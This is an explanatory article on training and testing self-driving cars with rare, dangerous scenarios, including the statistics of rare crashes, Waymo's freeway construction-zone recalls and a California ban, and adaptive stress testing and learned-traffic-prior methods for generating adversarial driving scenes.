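# Training self-driving cars on worst-case scenarios, from freeway merges to closed lanes

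## Why is ordinary driving data not enough?

A self-driving car senses its surroundings with cameras and other instruments, and software decides how it steers, brakes and accelerates. Developers produce much of that software by machine learning. They have more examples than they can use of most road situations, but each kind of collision or near-collision is so rare that even a large fleet records few examples of it. Developers therefore construct dangerous situations in simulation, often by searching for the worst thing the surrounding traffic could do, and train and test cars on them. Joining a freeway from an on-ramp, for example, is difficult because the car has only a few seconds to find a gap before its lane ends, and the gap depends on what other drivers do.

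Researchers call the car being trained or tested the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from other road users. A scenario is a short stretch of driving, defined by the road, the road users and how they move. It is safety-critical if road users collide or narrowly avoid colliding. Researchers often measure how close they are to colliding by time to collision, the number of seconds before two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. For example, an ego vehicle travelling at 25 metres per second, 30 metres behind a truck travelling at 15 metres per second, has a time to collision of three seconds.

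### How a driving policy learns

The driving policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the car perceives into steering, braking and acceleration. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which, at each step, the policy takes in the map and everything the road users have done so far, and returns the next state of the car it controls, called the ego vehicle. A simulator moves the other road users, and the process repeats for the next step, which is a tenth of a second later in the paper's data.

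Imitation learning fits the policy to recordings of human drivers. *Flow-ERD* (2026), a paper on simulated traffic, gives the standard loss for its plainest form, behaviour cloning, and the same loss serves for an ego vehicle:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log p_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid H_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is the recorded history of the scene up to moment $t$, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that followed, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that state. Training lowers the loss, which raises the probability of the human's choice in the situation the human faced.

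Once the policy drives, though, its inputs depend on its own earlier actions. Suppose a cloned policy enters the acceleration lane a little slower than the people in its data did. It misses the gap they would have used and has less of the lane left. Competent drivers rarely get into that position, so the policy has few examples to learn from, and its next action will probably make things worse. Researchers call this covariate shift. In the classic remedy, an algorithm named DAgger, the policy drives and an expert labels the right action in each unfamiliar state. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) argues that so much hand-labelling cannot scale to driving. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) uses no expert. It lets a prediction model drift in simulation, then trains it to return towards what the recorded vehicle went on to do. This corrects small errors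 in ordinary traffic, but the training won't include a truck swerving across the ramp unless a recording contains one.

Reinforcement learning trains the policy with a score instead of a recorded driver's actions. After each step the policy receives a reward $R_t$, a number that goes up a little for progress, down for harsh braking, and down a lot for a collision. The return is the total reward over a scenario, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ just below one, $G=\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the expected return. The policy can find manoeuvres that nobody recorded, and it can crash as often as training requires. But somebody has to write the reward by hand, and *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* describes such methods as hard to tune and often weaker on the road than in the simulator.

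Rare collisions already have too little effect on that expected return. Suppose a merge earns about 10 points for progress and comfort, a collision loses 1,000, and a policy collides once in a million merges. The collisions lower the expected return by 0.001 points, so making the throttle slightly smoother raises it more than eliminating them would.

### Log replay and closed-loop simulation

Simulators differ in how much the policy's actions affect the simulation. In an open-loop test they have no effect, because software only compares the proposed path with the recorded one and then continues the recording. Errors therefore cannot build up, and, as *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) points out, a network may propose waypoints that require more acceleration than the car can produce. The copycat problem in the title is that a network can also score well by extending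 the car's recent motion, since human drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing.

Log replay goes further by moving the ego vehicle as the policy directs, while other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever it does. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses this arrangement with simulated sensor input, which provides real trajectories and repeatable tests but traffic that cannot react. On a ramp, this can make merging either harder or easier than it would be in real traffic. If the recorded car merged ahead of a truck and the ego vehicle holds back instead, the replayed truck may drive straight through it. If the truck driver braked to let the recorded car in, the same gap opens for the ego vehicle, even if it gave no sign that it was about to merge.

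Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when recorded traffic is replayed around a car that departs from its recorded path. They took scenes from nuPlan, a public dataset of more than 1,000 hours of driving, and had a trained planner propose new paths. They kept the paths that were drivable and got in the way of other vehicles, then checked them by hand. This left 2,636 scenes, each with eight seconds of simulated driving. In 900 of them the car departed sideways, for instance by changing lanes or merging at a different position. When the recorded traffic was replayed against the new paths, at least one vehicle collided with the ego vehicle in 83.46 per cent of scenes, and the time to collision fell below half a second in 98.14 per cent. These rates don't apply to log replay in general, because the paths were chosen to cause conflict. But vehicles also compete for space in a merge, and developers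 can learn very little from replay in such scenes.

In closed-loop simulation, the ego vehicle's actions affect what it encounters next. In its full form, the other drivers also respond to the ego vehicle. This requires models of those drivers, which *DriveE2E* warns may be unstable or unrealistic.

### The curse of rarity

Even a good simulator needs scenes to start from, and recorded driving contains few dangerous ones. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes a dataset from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. The dataset covers the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together account for much of the risk. An automated search of recorded driving kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent of the total. Human reviewers then rejected about 70 per cent of what it found, leaving 0.03 per cent of the total.

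Which situations belong in the tail depends on how they are counted. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) ranks situations by their frequency in an older dataset, nuScenes, and places those beyond the first 80 per cent of the total in the tail. These include lane changes, overtaking and driving at night. The dataset also deliberately includes construction zones and road closures. Lane changes are uncommon in nuScenes only because cars mostly drive straight ahead. A developer can get more examples of them by collecting more data, but fatal merges are many orders of magnitude rarer and need a different remedy.

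Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the shape of the distribution is beside the point. The trouble, on their account, comes from very rare events combined with a very large number of variables (weather, road layout, the behaviour of everyone nearby), and it affects learning as much as testing. Their argument concerns the gradient, the direction in which training moves the network's parameters. Training estimates each component of it by averaging over $n$ samples:

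$$\tilde\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i$$

where $Y_i$ is the contribution of sample $i$. Now divide the samples into ordinary ones and a safety-critical set $B$ with probability $\rho$, and suppose that the ordinary contributions average out to zero. The true gradient $\mu$ then comes entirely from $B$, yet every ordinary sample still adds its own scatter. Consider a second estimate, $\hat\mu$, which keeps the same $n$ samples but sets the ordinary contributions to zero. It has the same expected value. If $Y^2$ is also about as large on average inside $B$ as outside, then

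$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\rho\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-\mu^2}{n}\;\le\;\rho\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-\mu^2}{n}=\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\mu)$$

For an event with a probability of one in a million, ordinary driving therefore increases the variance at least a millionfold, and the typical error a thousandfold. Liu and Feng call the growth exponential in rarity because they measure rarity in powers of ten, but it is inversely proportional to the probability itself.

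The zero-average condition is plausible for learning to avoid crashes but not for learning to drive, because ordinary merges do teach a policy how to merge. The condition on $Y^2$ fits best at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random. Liu and Feng acknowledge that they chose both conditions to simplify the analysis, but maintain that the variance still rises steeply when the conditions hold only roughly.

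Filtering out ordinary driving also does not add dangerous driving to the data. If every critical sample carried the same signal, the relative error of $\hat\mu$ would be about $1/\sqrt{n\rho}$, so ten per cent accuracy would take about a hundred critical events. If one sample in a million is critical, that requires about a hundred million samples. Near misses ease the shortage somewhat. Liu and Feng argue in an earlier preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), that $B$ has to include them anyway, because the network needs examples of success as well as failure. They also caution that much of a crash recording may be uneventful driving before the dangerous manoeuvre begins, which gives the network nothing to learn from.

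The shortage gets worse as the driving policy improves, because a policy that crashes half as often needs twice as much driving to produce the same number of crashes. Unbalanced data is also a problem for perception. According to Liu and Feng, standard methods for handling it usually work for imbalances below a thousand to one, while the imbalance in safety-critical driving often exceeds a million to one.

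Recent driving models still do badly on such scenes. *OpenLongTail* (2026) tested two Nvidia models, without extra long-tail training, on rare events in a closed-loop simulator. Alpamayo R1 collided in 58.8 per cent of the scenes and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, in 61.1 per cent. In work zones, each collided half the time. The results for single categories, which include 33.3, 50 and 100 per cent, suggest that each category had only a few scenes, so the difference between the two models means little. The finding that both crashed in more than half of a deliberately hard set of scenes is more reliable.

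### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Testing on the road runs into the same arithmetic. Suppose that a car has a probability $r$ of a fatal event in each mile, constant and independent from mile to mile. It completes $n$ miles without one with probability $(1-r)^n\approx e^{-rn}$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below $r$, a tester needs a clean record so long that a car with rate $r$ would achieve it at most 5 per cent of the time:

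$$e^{-rn}\le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 20}{r}\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

The human benchmark is the number of deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, which the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) projects a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which makes the required distance, $3/r$, about 273 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives the latest figure, an estimated 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to about 294 million miles. The full-year rate is the steadier benchmark because the first-half rate tends to be lower (1.05 against 1.10 in 2025).

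The argument goes back to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND. Using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Driverless fleets have since grown far beyond that, but the rule gives only a minimum, because a single death during the test raises the requirement from $3/r$ to about $4.7/r$, or roughly 430 million miles at the 2025 rate. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

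Less severe outcomes take fewer miles to check. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule requires about 4 million miles. The rule also assumes that the car stays the same throughout, so strictly speaking, a major software update restarts the count. A fleet that completed 273 million miles without a death would also have no fatal crash of its own to learn from. Simulation can avoid the need for so many road miles by staging rare events more often than they occur and weighting the results to reflect their true frequency (importance sampling).

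### Three meanings of "worst case"

Anyone who stages dangerous scenes has to choose which dangers to include, and "worst case" can mean three things. For example, an ego vehicle might be on a ramp, 150 metres from the end of its lane, with a truck alongside in the lane it needs to enter.

*The most damaging behaviour open to an adversary.* An adversary is a simulated road user, here the truck, whose behaviour the developer chooses so as to make the ego vehicle fail. Training looks for the policy with the best return against the most harmful behaviour $a$ in a permitted set $\mathcal{A}$:

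$$\max_\theta\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;\mathbb{E}[\,G(\theta,a)\,]$$

How often real trucks behave like that matters only through the choice of $\mathcal{A}$, the set of behaviours the truck is allowed. That choice is crucial, because if the truck may ram the ego vehicle at will, no policy can avoid a crash and there is nothing to learn. Developers therefore restrict $\mathcal{A}$, for example with a traffic prior, a model trained on recorded driving to estimate how likely each movement is. To test the trained policy, they search for any permitted behaviour that still causes a crash.

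"Worst case" can mean the worst few per cent of outcomes. Here the truck's behaviour varies as it does in real traffic, and training raises the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of merges, called the conditional value at risk. How often each outcome occurs now matters a great deal. If one merge in a million ends in a collision, the worst 1 per cent of a million merges contains that collision and 9,999 other merges, most of them merely unpleasant. Choosing $\alpha$ small enough to isolate the collisions brings back the shortage of data. A test of worst-case performance in this sense has to sample traffic in realistic proportions or correct for any difference.

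"Worst case" can mean the worst event that a regulator calls foreseeable. The regulator decides which hazards a car must handle within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work). The rule might cover a truck that drifts over the lane line at a stated speed and distance, but not one that reverses down the freeway. A developer can train directly on the listed hazards. The test is pass or fail, so a single failure on a listed hazard counts against the car however rare the event is, but a crash outside the list may not count at all.

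A policy can do well on one meaning of "worst case" and badly on another. A policy trained only against a hostile truck may learn to stop the car at the end of the ramp and wait. The truck then cannot hit the car, but the driver behind, whom the adversary never controlled, may rear-end it.

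## How have self-driving cars failed at freeway ramps and lane closures?

### What makes a ramp hard

A car that stops at the end of a ramp has to join fast traffic from a standstill, but even a normal merge leaves little room. For example, a car that comes off the bend of a ramp at 15 metres per second (34 mph) and gains 2 metres per second every second needs 7 seconds and 154 metres to match freeway traffic moving at 29 metres per second (65 mph). On a 200-metre acceleration lane, that leaves 46 metres, or about a second and a half at that speed.

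In those 7 seconds the freeway traffic travels 203 metres, 49 more than the car, so the gap the car can use started about 50 metres behind it. A wall, bridge or slope may hide that stretch of freeway until late, so a driver often has to start accelerating before seeing the gap.

Merging is harder because other drivers react to the car. Someone on the freeway may slow down to let the car in just as the car slows down to let that person past. Their relative positions then hardly change while the car runs out of lane. If no gap opens, the car can move onto the shoulder, but many ramps have none. A car that has stopped in the lane needs 14.5 seconds to get back to 29 metres per second. Traffic gains 210 metres on it in that time, so it has to wait for a gap longer than that.

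### Two cars that stopped in the wrong place

In October 2025 Waymo was testing its cars on freeways but had not yet cleared all of them to drive there. On a rainy Saturday morning, a routing error sent one of the uncleared cars onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. The car could not continue and had no shoulder to pull onto, so it stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) gives the sequence from Waymo's crash report. Four vehicles came down the ramp and drove round the car. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, a Honda SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup swerved right, broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing hit the Waymo. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain but declined to go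 to hospital.

A rough calculation explains the danger of that spot. Take a driver who enters at $v = 20$ metres per second (45 mph), sees the stopped car only at the end of the ramp, reacts in $t_r = 1$ second and brakes at $b = 6$ metres per second squared. The distance needed to stop is

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 20 + \frac{400}{12} \approx 53 \text{ metres}$$

The stopped car is 30 metres away, a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. The driver covers 20 of those metres before touching the brake, then slows at 6 metres per second squared and hits the car at $\sqrt{400 - 2\cdot 6\cdot 10} \approx 16.7$ metres per second, or 37 mph. Only a driver who entered below about 14 metres per second (31 mph) could stop in time. If a wet road limited braking to 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance from 20 metres per second would rise to 70 metres. These numbers are illustrative, and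 the four drivers who got past presumably saw the car sooner or steered round it. The Honda's driver had no empty lane alongside to steer into.

The next case rests on weaker evidence, a Reddit post from early March 2026. A passenger in Miami wrote that construction had brought their Waymo to the edge of its permitted area, where it braked hard and stopped diagonally across a freeway on-ramp. By this account, which Understanding AI repeats, the car stayed there for 45 minutes until it was towed, and several drivers had to swerve. Nobody crashed. When the *Miami New Times* asked about the story, Waymo did not dispute it and replied that the event "did not meet our standard for operational excellence".

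Both cars had reached the limits of their operational design domain. A driverless car has nobody on board to take over when this happens, so it usually stops. Stopping is often the safest thing to do on a city street, but just past an on-ramp it puts an obstacle in front of drivers who have little time to see it.

### Past the signs and between the cones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The following spring, its cars began driving into places that road crews had closed.

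The fullest account of these failures is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form on which the manufacturer describes a defect to the regulator. On 11 April 2026, one Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a ramp closure and into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Road authorities had planned these closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures.

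On 18 May seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones marking off a neighbouring lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Elliot Slade, a passenger on Highway 101 that month, described a similar incident in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026): "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away." He told CBS News he had seen construction signs, lights and police in the distance. The car eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

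On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all those with its fifth-generation system that could use freeways without a driver. According to the recall report, the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Training would need to improve a car's perception if it did not recognise a row of cones, or change how it ranks dangers if it recognised them and drove through anyway. Waymo does not name the other hazards or say how many of the seven cars made each mistake.

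The remedy dealt with both causes. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had it. The company says the software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, slows the car when it may be inside one, and improves its response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and let remote staff do more for a car that enters one. The recall report includes no test results, so outsiders cannot tell how much these changes helped.

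Sources disagree about when the cars returned to the freeway. According to the recall report, Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Newsradio WOOD 1300's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported the resumption in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles on 30 July, and Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, writes that rides came back gradually from late July. Waymo may have driven on freeways without paying passengers for about five weeks before offering public rides there again, which would explain the different dates, but no source confirms this.

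### The entries of autumn 2026

The new software did not end the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from Waymo's later recall documents that its cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and in three more on 9 November. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* adds that cones, patrol cars or work vehicles marked the closures in the first eight incidents. On 6 November, Waymo tightened the limits on where its cars could drive, but the three cars in the 9 November incidents still entered a coned-off construction area. Waymo tightened the limits again on 10 and 11 November.

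Two of the autumn incidents drew the attention of the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state. Three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

The next day, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280, slowing and holding traffic behind patrol cars so that a crew could clear debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a passenger's video in which a Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and officers closed the gap. Rivers adds that the car was briefly on the shoulder. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the Highway Patrol confirmed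 several officers had used their vehicles to block the car, and said it then stayed back with the other traffic.

A traffic break is harder to prepare for than planned roadworks because it isn't on any schedule, there may be no cones or signs, and the closure moves. Human drivers understand it from how the patrol cars behave.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on every freeway in California. The order covers Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so testing with a person at the wheel still seems to be allowed. The public learned of the order on 17 November. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active zones with workers, vehicles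 and equipment, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May. Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations before the department will consider lifting the order.

Waymo then also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. The company said the encounters on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and Potter quotes it calling them "largely isolated incidents". Waymo also says its overall rate of serious crashes is far below that of human drivers.

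On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One covered 4,488 vehicles, which Waymo said may, in "unusual circumstances", enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent remedy.

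The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Tiền Phong describes the collision that led to it, at an ordinary intersection in May. A Waymo correctly stopped for an officer's signal, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the road ahead cleared, the car drove on without permission and collided with another vehicle. The software had recognised the instruction but did not keep following it once the officer was out of sight. A car in a closed lane could make a similar mistake by treating the lane as open again after the last visible cone, though Waymo has not said that this happened.

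### How strong is the evidence of a recurring fault?

The DMV calls the incursions recurring, while Waymo calls them largely isolated. The dates support the DMV's description. Cars still entered closed lanes after operational changes in April, a software update in June and new limits on 6 November. The recall report lists 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the later documents list 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November.

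The June software may have helped even though those totals were similar. Waymo had more cars by the autumn and had added Austin to its freeway markets, and it had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. A fair comparison would need the number of closures its cars encountered in each period, which Waymo has not published. The cars may have handled a far larger share of them correctly in October than in May. Even so, enough entries remained for a regulator to conclude that the correction had not worked.

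The entries also came in clusters. All 13 in the spring happened on three days, probably because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same kind of closure. When one Waymo misreads a set of cones, every other Waymo on that road is more likely to misread them too, which is much less true of human drivers. This weakens any calculation that treats each mile or each car as an independent trial, including the estimate of the miles needed to prove a car safe.

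Waymo reports no collisions in the 11 autumn incidents, but 11 is too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. By the same 95 per cent test used for miles without a death, the collision rate could be as high as nearly one in four entries, and the evidence is even weaker because the incidents were clustered. The true rate may be much lower, but a worker on foot behind the cones has little protection if a car enters at freeway speed.

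### A closed lane in China

Closed lanes have also caused problems for other makers' systems, with worse results. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, crashed on an expressway in China's Anhui province, killing three people. The car was running a driver-assistance function, which steers and controls speed while a human driver remains responsible and has to watch the road.

According to Xiaomi's account of the vehicle's data, published on 1 April 2025, roadworks had closed the car's side of the expressway and diverted traffic onto the opposite side. The car was travelling at 116 km/h when the system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier at roughly 97 km/h, between two and four seconds after the warning. With a one-second reaction time and the same braking as in the ramp example,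 a car needs about 119 metres and more than six seconds to stop from 116 km/h.

The system recognised that something was in the way, but too late for either the software or the driver to stop. A test that measured only whether the system detected the closure would have counted this as a success. The handover also caused a delay. A driverless car avoids that delay, but has no human to correct it if it fails to detect the closure at all.

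### Three kinds of failure

Self-driving cars have failed at freeway ramps and lane closures in three ways: misjudging other drivers, not recognising that the road has changed, and stopping in a dangerous place. Developers need to know what went wrong in each case because different mistakes require different simulated scenes.

None of the incidents above began with a self-driving car pulling into a gap that was too small, although merging is hard enough that one would expect the cars to misjudge other drivers. The closest case is the traffic break, in which the Waymo did not respond to the patrol cars as the other drivers did. Understanding AI also describes a crash in Phoenix in December 2025, in which a Waymo braked and changed lanes after a dog entered the road, and another vehicle rear-ended it. The other driver may not have expected the braking. Such cases may be more common than the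 public record suggests, because a bad merge that ends in a near miss usually goes unreported, so the record cannot show how often each kind of failure occurs. To target misjudgments of other drivers, a developer can vary how the surrounding vehicles move, for example by using an adversary that closes gaps or does not yield.

Most of the recorded entries involved a road that had changed. An adversary that controls only a truck can't reproduce them, however aggressively it drives, because the danger comes from the signs, the cones and the work behind them. A developer has to alter the road, for example by widening the space between two cones, hiding a sign behind a truck or replacing the cones with a patrol car. The training reward has to change as well, because one based only on progress and avoiding collisions would reinforce driving through an empty work zone without hitting anything.

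The US 101 crash exposes a different gap in the scoring. The Waymo had been stopped for more than two minutes when the two other vehicles collided, and neither touched it. An eight-second simulation, like the scenes that Zhang and colleagues built from nuPlan, would have ended long before the crash. A longer simulation would also have missed it if it counted only the ego vehicle's own collisions. Training a policy to avoid stopping in such a place requires scenes that continue after it stops, with new traffic coming down the ramp, and a penalty for crashes it causes between other vehicles.

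Correcting one kind of failure can also make another more likely. Suppose that the car's sensors suggest a closed lane with probability $p$. Let $C_e$ be the cost of driving on into a lane that really is closed, and $C_b$ the cost of braking sharply in one that is open. Braking is the better choice when

$$p\,C_e > (1-p)\,C_b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_e}$$

If entering a closed lane is 50 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability $p$ that the lane is closed exceeds about 2 per cent. Near that threshold, it would brake in about 50 open lanes for every closed one, each time with traffic behind it. If the developer sets $C_b$, the penalty for needless braking, too high, the car drives through cones to avoid being hit from behind. That would fit Waymo's description of software that gave other hazards too much priority, though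 the company has not published how its software weighs them. Training scenes therefore have to include both closed lanes and open lanes with a stray cone on the shoulder and a truck close behind.

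## How are rare and dangerous scenes created?

Some developers create dangerous scenes by rebuilding a crash that happened. Others take an uneventful recording and change it until the ego vehicle fails. Either way, they have to decide what may vary, such as a van's speed or a cone's position, and what the computer should aim for. If it searches only for collisions, it often has another road user drive or walk straight into the ego vehicle, and a driving policy learns nothing from that.

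### Rebuilding a crash that happened

Investigators can often work out how vehicles moved before a crash from skid marks, damage, video and data stored by modern cars. A simulator adjusts the vehicles' speeds and positions until the simulated crash fits this evidence. A developer then replays the scene with the self-driving car replacing one of the vehicles.

The developer can vary any detail that the evidence leaves unknown. For example, if nobody knew how fast the next vehicle came down the ramp towards the stopped Waymo on US 101, the developer could try different speeds. The resulting scenes would range from ones where an ego vehicle in that vehicle's place could easily brake in time to ones where it could not avoid a crash.

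A scene reconstructed from a real crash is plausible because the crash happened. The main expense is skilled labour, which software may reduce. *VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions CrashAgent, a system that turns crash reports into simulations. Other limits are harder to remove. As in any log replay, the other drivers' movements make less sense the more the ego vehicle departs from what the original driver did. Crash records also consist mostly of human mistakes, so they would contain few scenes like the one on US 101.

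### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing starts from an ordinary scene and searches for the most likely way it could end in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrated the method on software that keeps aircraft from colliding, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to cars.

In one experiment, a simulated car approaches a pedestrian crossing. At every step, the search sets six numbers for each pedestrian. Two are the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road, and four are errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. A crash can therefore result from odd walking, faulty sensing or both. The search only has to start the simulator, advance it by one step and check whether the car has hit anyone, so it doesn't need access to the driving policy's internals.

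Reinforcement learning chooses the numbers, using a reward that favours crashes and penalises strange behaviour:

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the car hits a pedestrian}\\ -10{,}000-1{,}000\,d & \text{if time runs out first}\\ -\log(1+M) & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the car and the closest pedestrian when time runs out. $M$, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the chosen accelerations and errors lie from their normal values, in standard deviations. The penalty for not finding a crash is so large that the search leads to very strange behaviour if nothing milder causes one, but among behaviours that cause a crash, it selects the least strange.

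The term in the distance $d$ guides the search towards its first crash. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that without this guide, a search rewarded more for likely actions may learn to take only those and never find a failure. Their alternative, the go-explore algorithm, saves promising situations and returns to them to explore further. It found failures without the distance term in scenes where other reinforcement-learning methods found none.

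The distance between two vehicles is an obvious guide in a search for dangerous scenes on a ramp. It doesn't help with closed lanes, because a car can drive into one without coming near another vehicle. A developer would need a different guide, such as the distance driven past the first cone, or a search method that doesn't need a guide.

Koren and colleagues counted the simulator steps each search method needed. Reinforcement learning needed 800,000 to a million steps for each of three scenes, while Monte Carlo tree search, an older technique, needed between 1.85 million and 1.6 billion for a hundred runs. A million steps takes little compute when the simulator contains one car and two pedestrians, but if generating camera images added a tenth of a second to each step, the search would take about 28 hours.

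The search exposed a flaw in one of the three scenes. The car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb, so it could react too late to a pedestrian walking briskly towards the road. Koren and colleagues concluded that it should account for people beyond the kerb. They had used a simple driving model they knew was unsafe, so the experiment shows that the search can find a flaw, but not that commercial cars have this one. Lee also describes a variant that finds failures that occur in one system but not in another, which a developer could use to compare a new software release with the old one.

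### Crashes that teach nothing

In the other two scenes, the pedestrian was to blame. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. The search returned 25 failures, the maximum possible. In every one, the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then moved too close to the car.

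Scenes in which the adversary hits the ego vehicle no matter what the ego vehicle does are useless for training as well as for testing. Every action earns the same return, so the crash only adds noise to the gradient. If some actions earn slightly more, they may be the wrong ones, such as staying on the ramp.

Corso and colleagues first tried counting a crash only if the car had been at fault. They judged fault by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that defines a safe distance between road users and the proper response when they get too close. Before they added this condition, the car was blameless in most of the crashes. Afterwards, it had behaved improperly at some point in every crash, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time.

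However, the outcome depends on the settings. Under the paper's limits on acceleration and braking, a car following another at 29 metres per second must stay about 34 metres behind if it takes a second to react, but may follow at no distance if it reacts instantly. Corso and colleagues used a reaction time of zero because their simulated car had no delay, and they warn that developers should choose such values with care.

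A separate experiment rewarded the search for finding failures that differed from those it had already found. Of the 25 new failures, four were the fault of a car that braked too little for a pedestrian, and six involved one car getting too close to the other. In the remaining 15, a pedestrian still approached a car that could do nothing about it, so rewarding variety alone removed less than half of the useless cases.

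Many methods also limit adversaries to movements that a vehicle can physically make. They commonly use the kinematic bicycle model, which represents a car by one front and one rear wheel and lets it turn only by steering while it rolls forwards or backwards. This prevents an adversary from sliding sideways into the ego vehicle, but not from ramming it, because a real car can do that too.

### Moving traffic with a learned model

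Another approach limits the adversary to plausible driving. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method, STRIVE. It trains a neural network on nuScenes to summarise each vehicle's future as a short list of numbers, $z$. One part of the network turns these lists into paths for all the vehicles together. Another part, the traffic prior, estimates how likely each $z$ is, given the road and the last two seconds of traffic. Adjusting $z$ slightly makes a vehicle drive a little differently, usually in a way that still resembles recorded driving.

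STRIVE keeps the first two seconds of a recorded scene and changes the next six. It adjusts the $z$ of every vehicle around the ego vehicle to minimise

$$\sum_{i,t}\delta_{it}\,\lVert y_t^i-\hat y_t\rVert^2\;-\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_i\log p(z_i)$$

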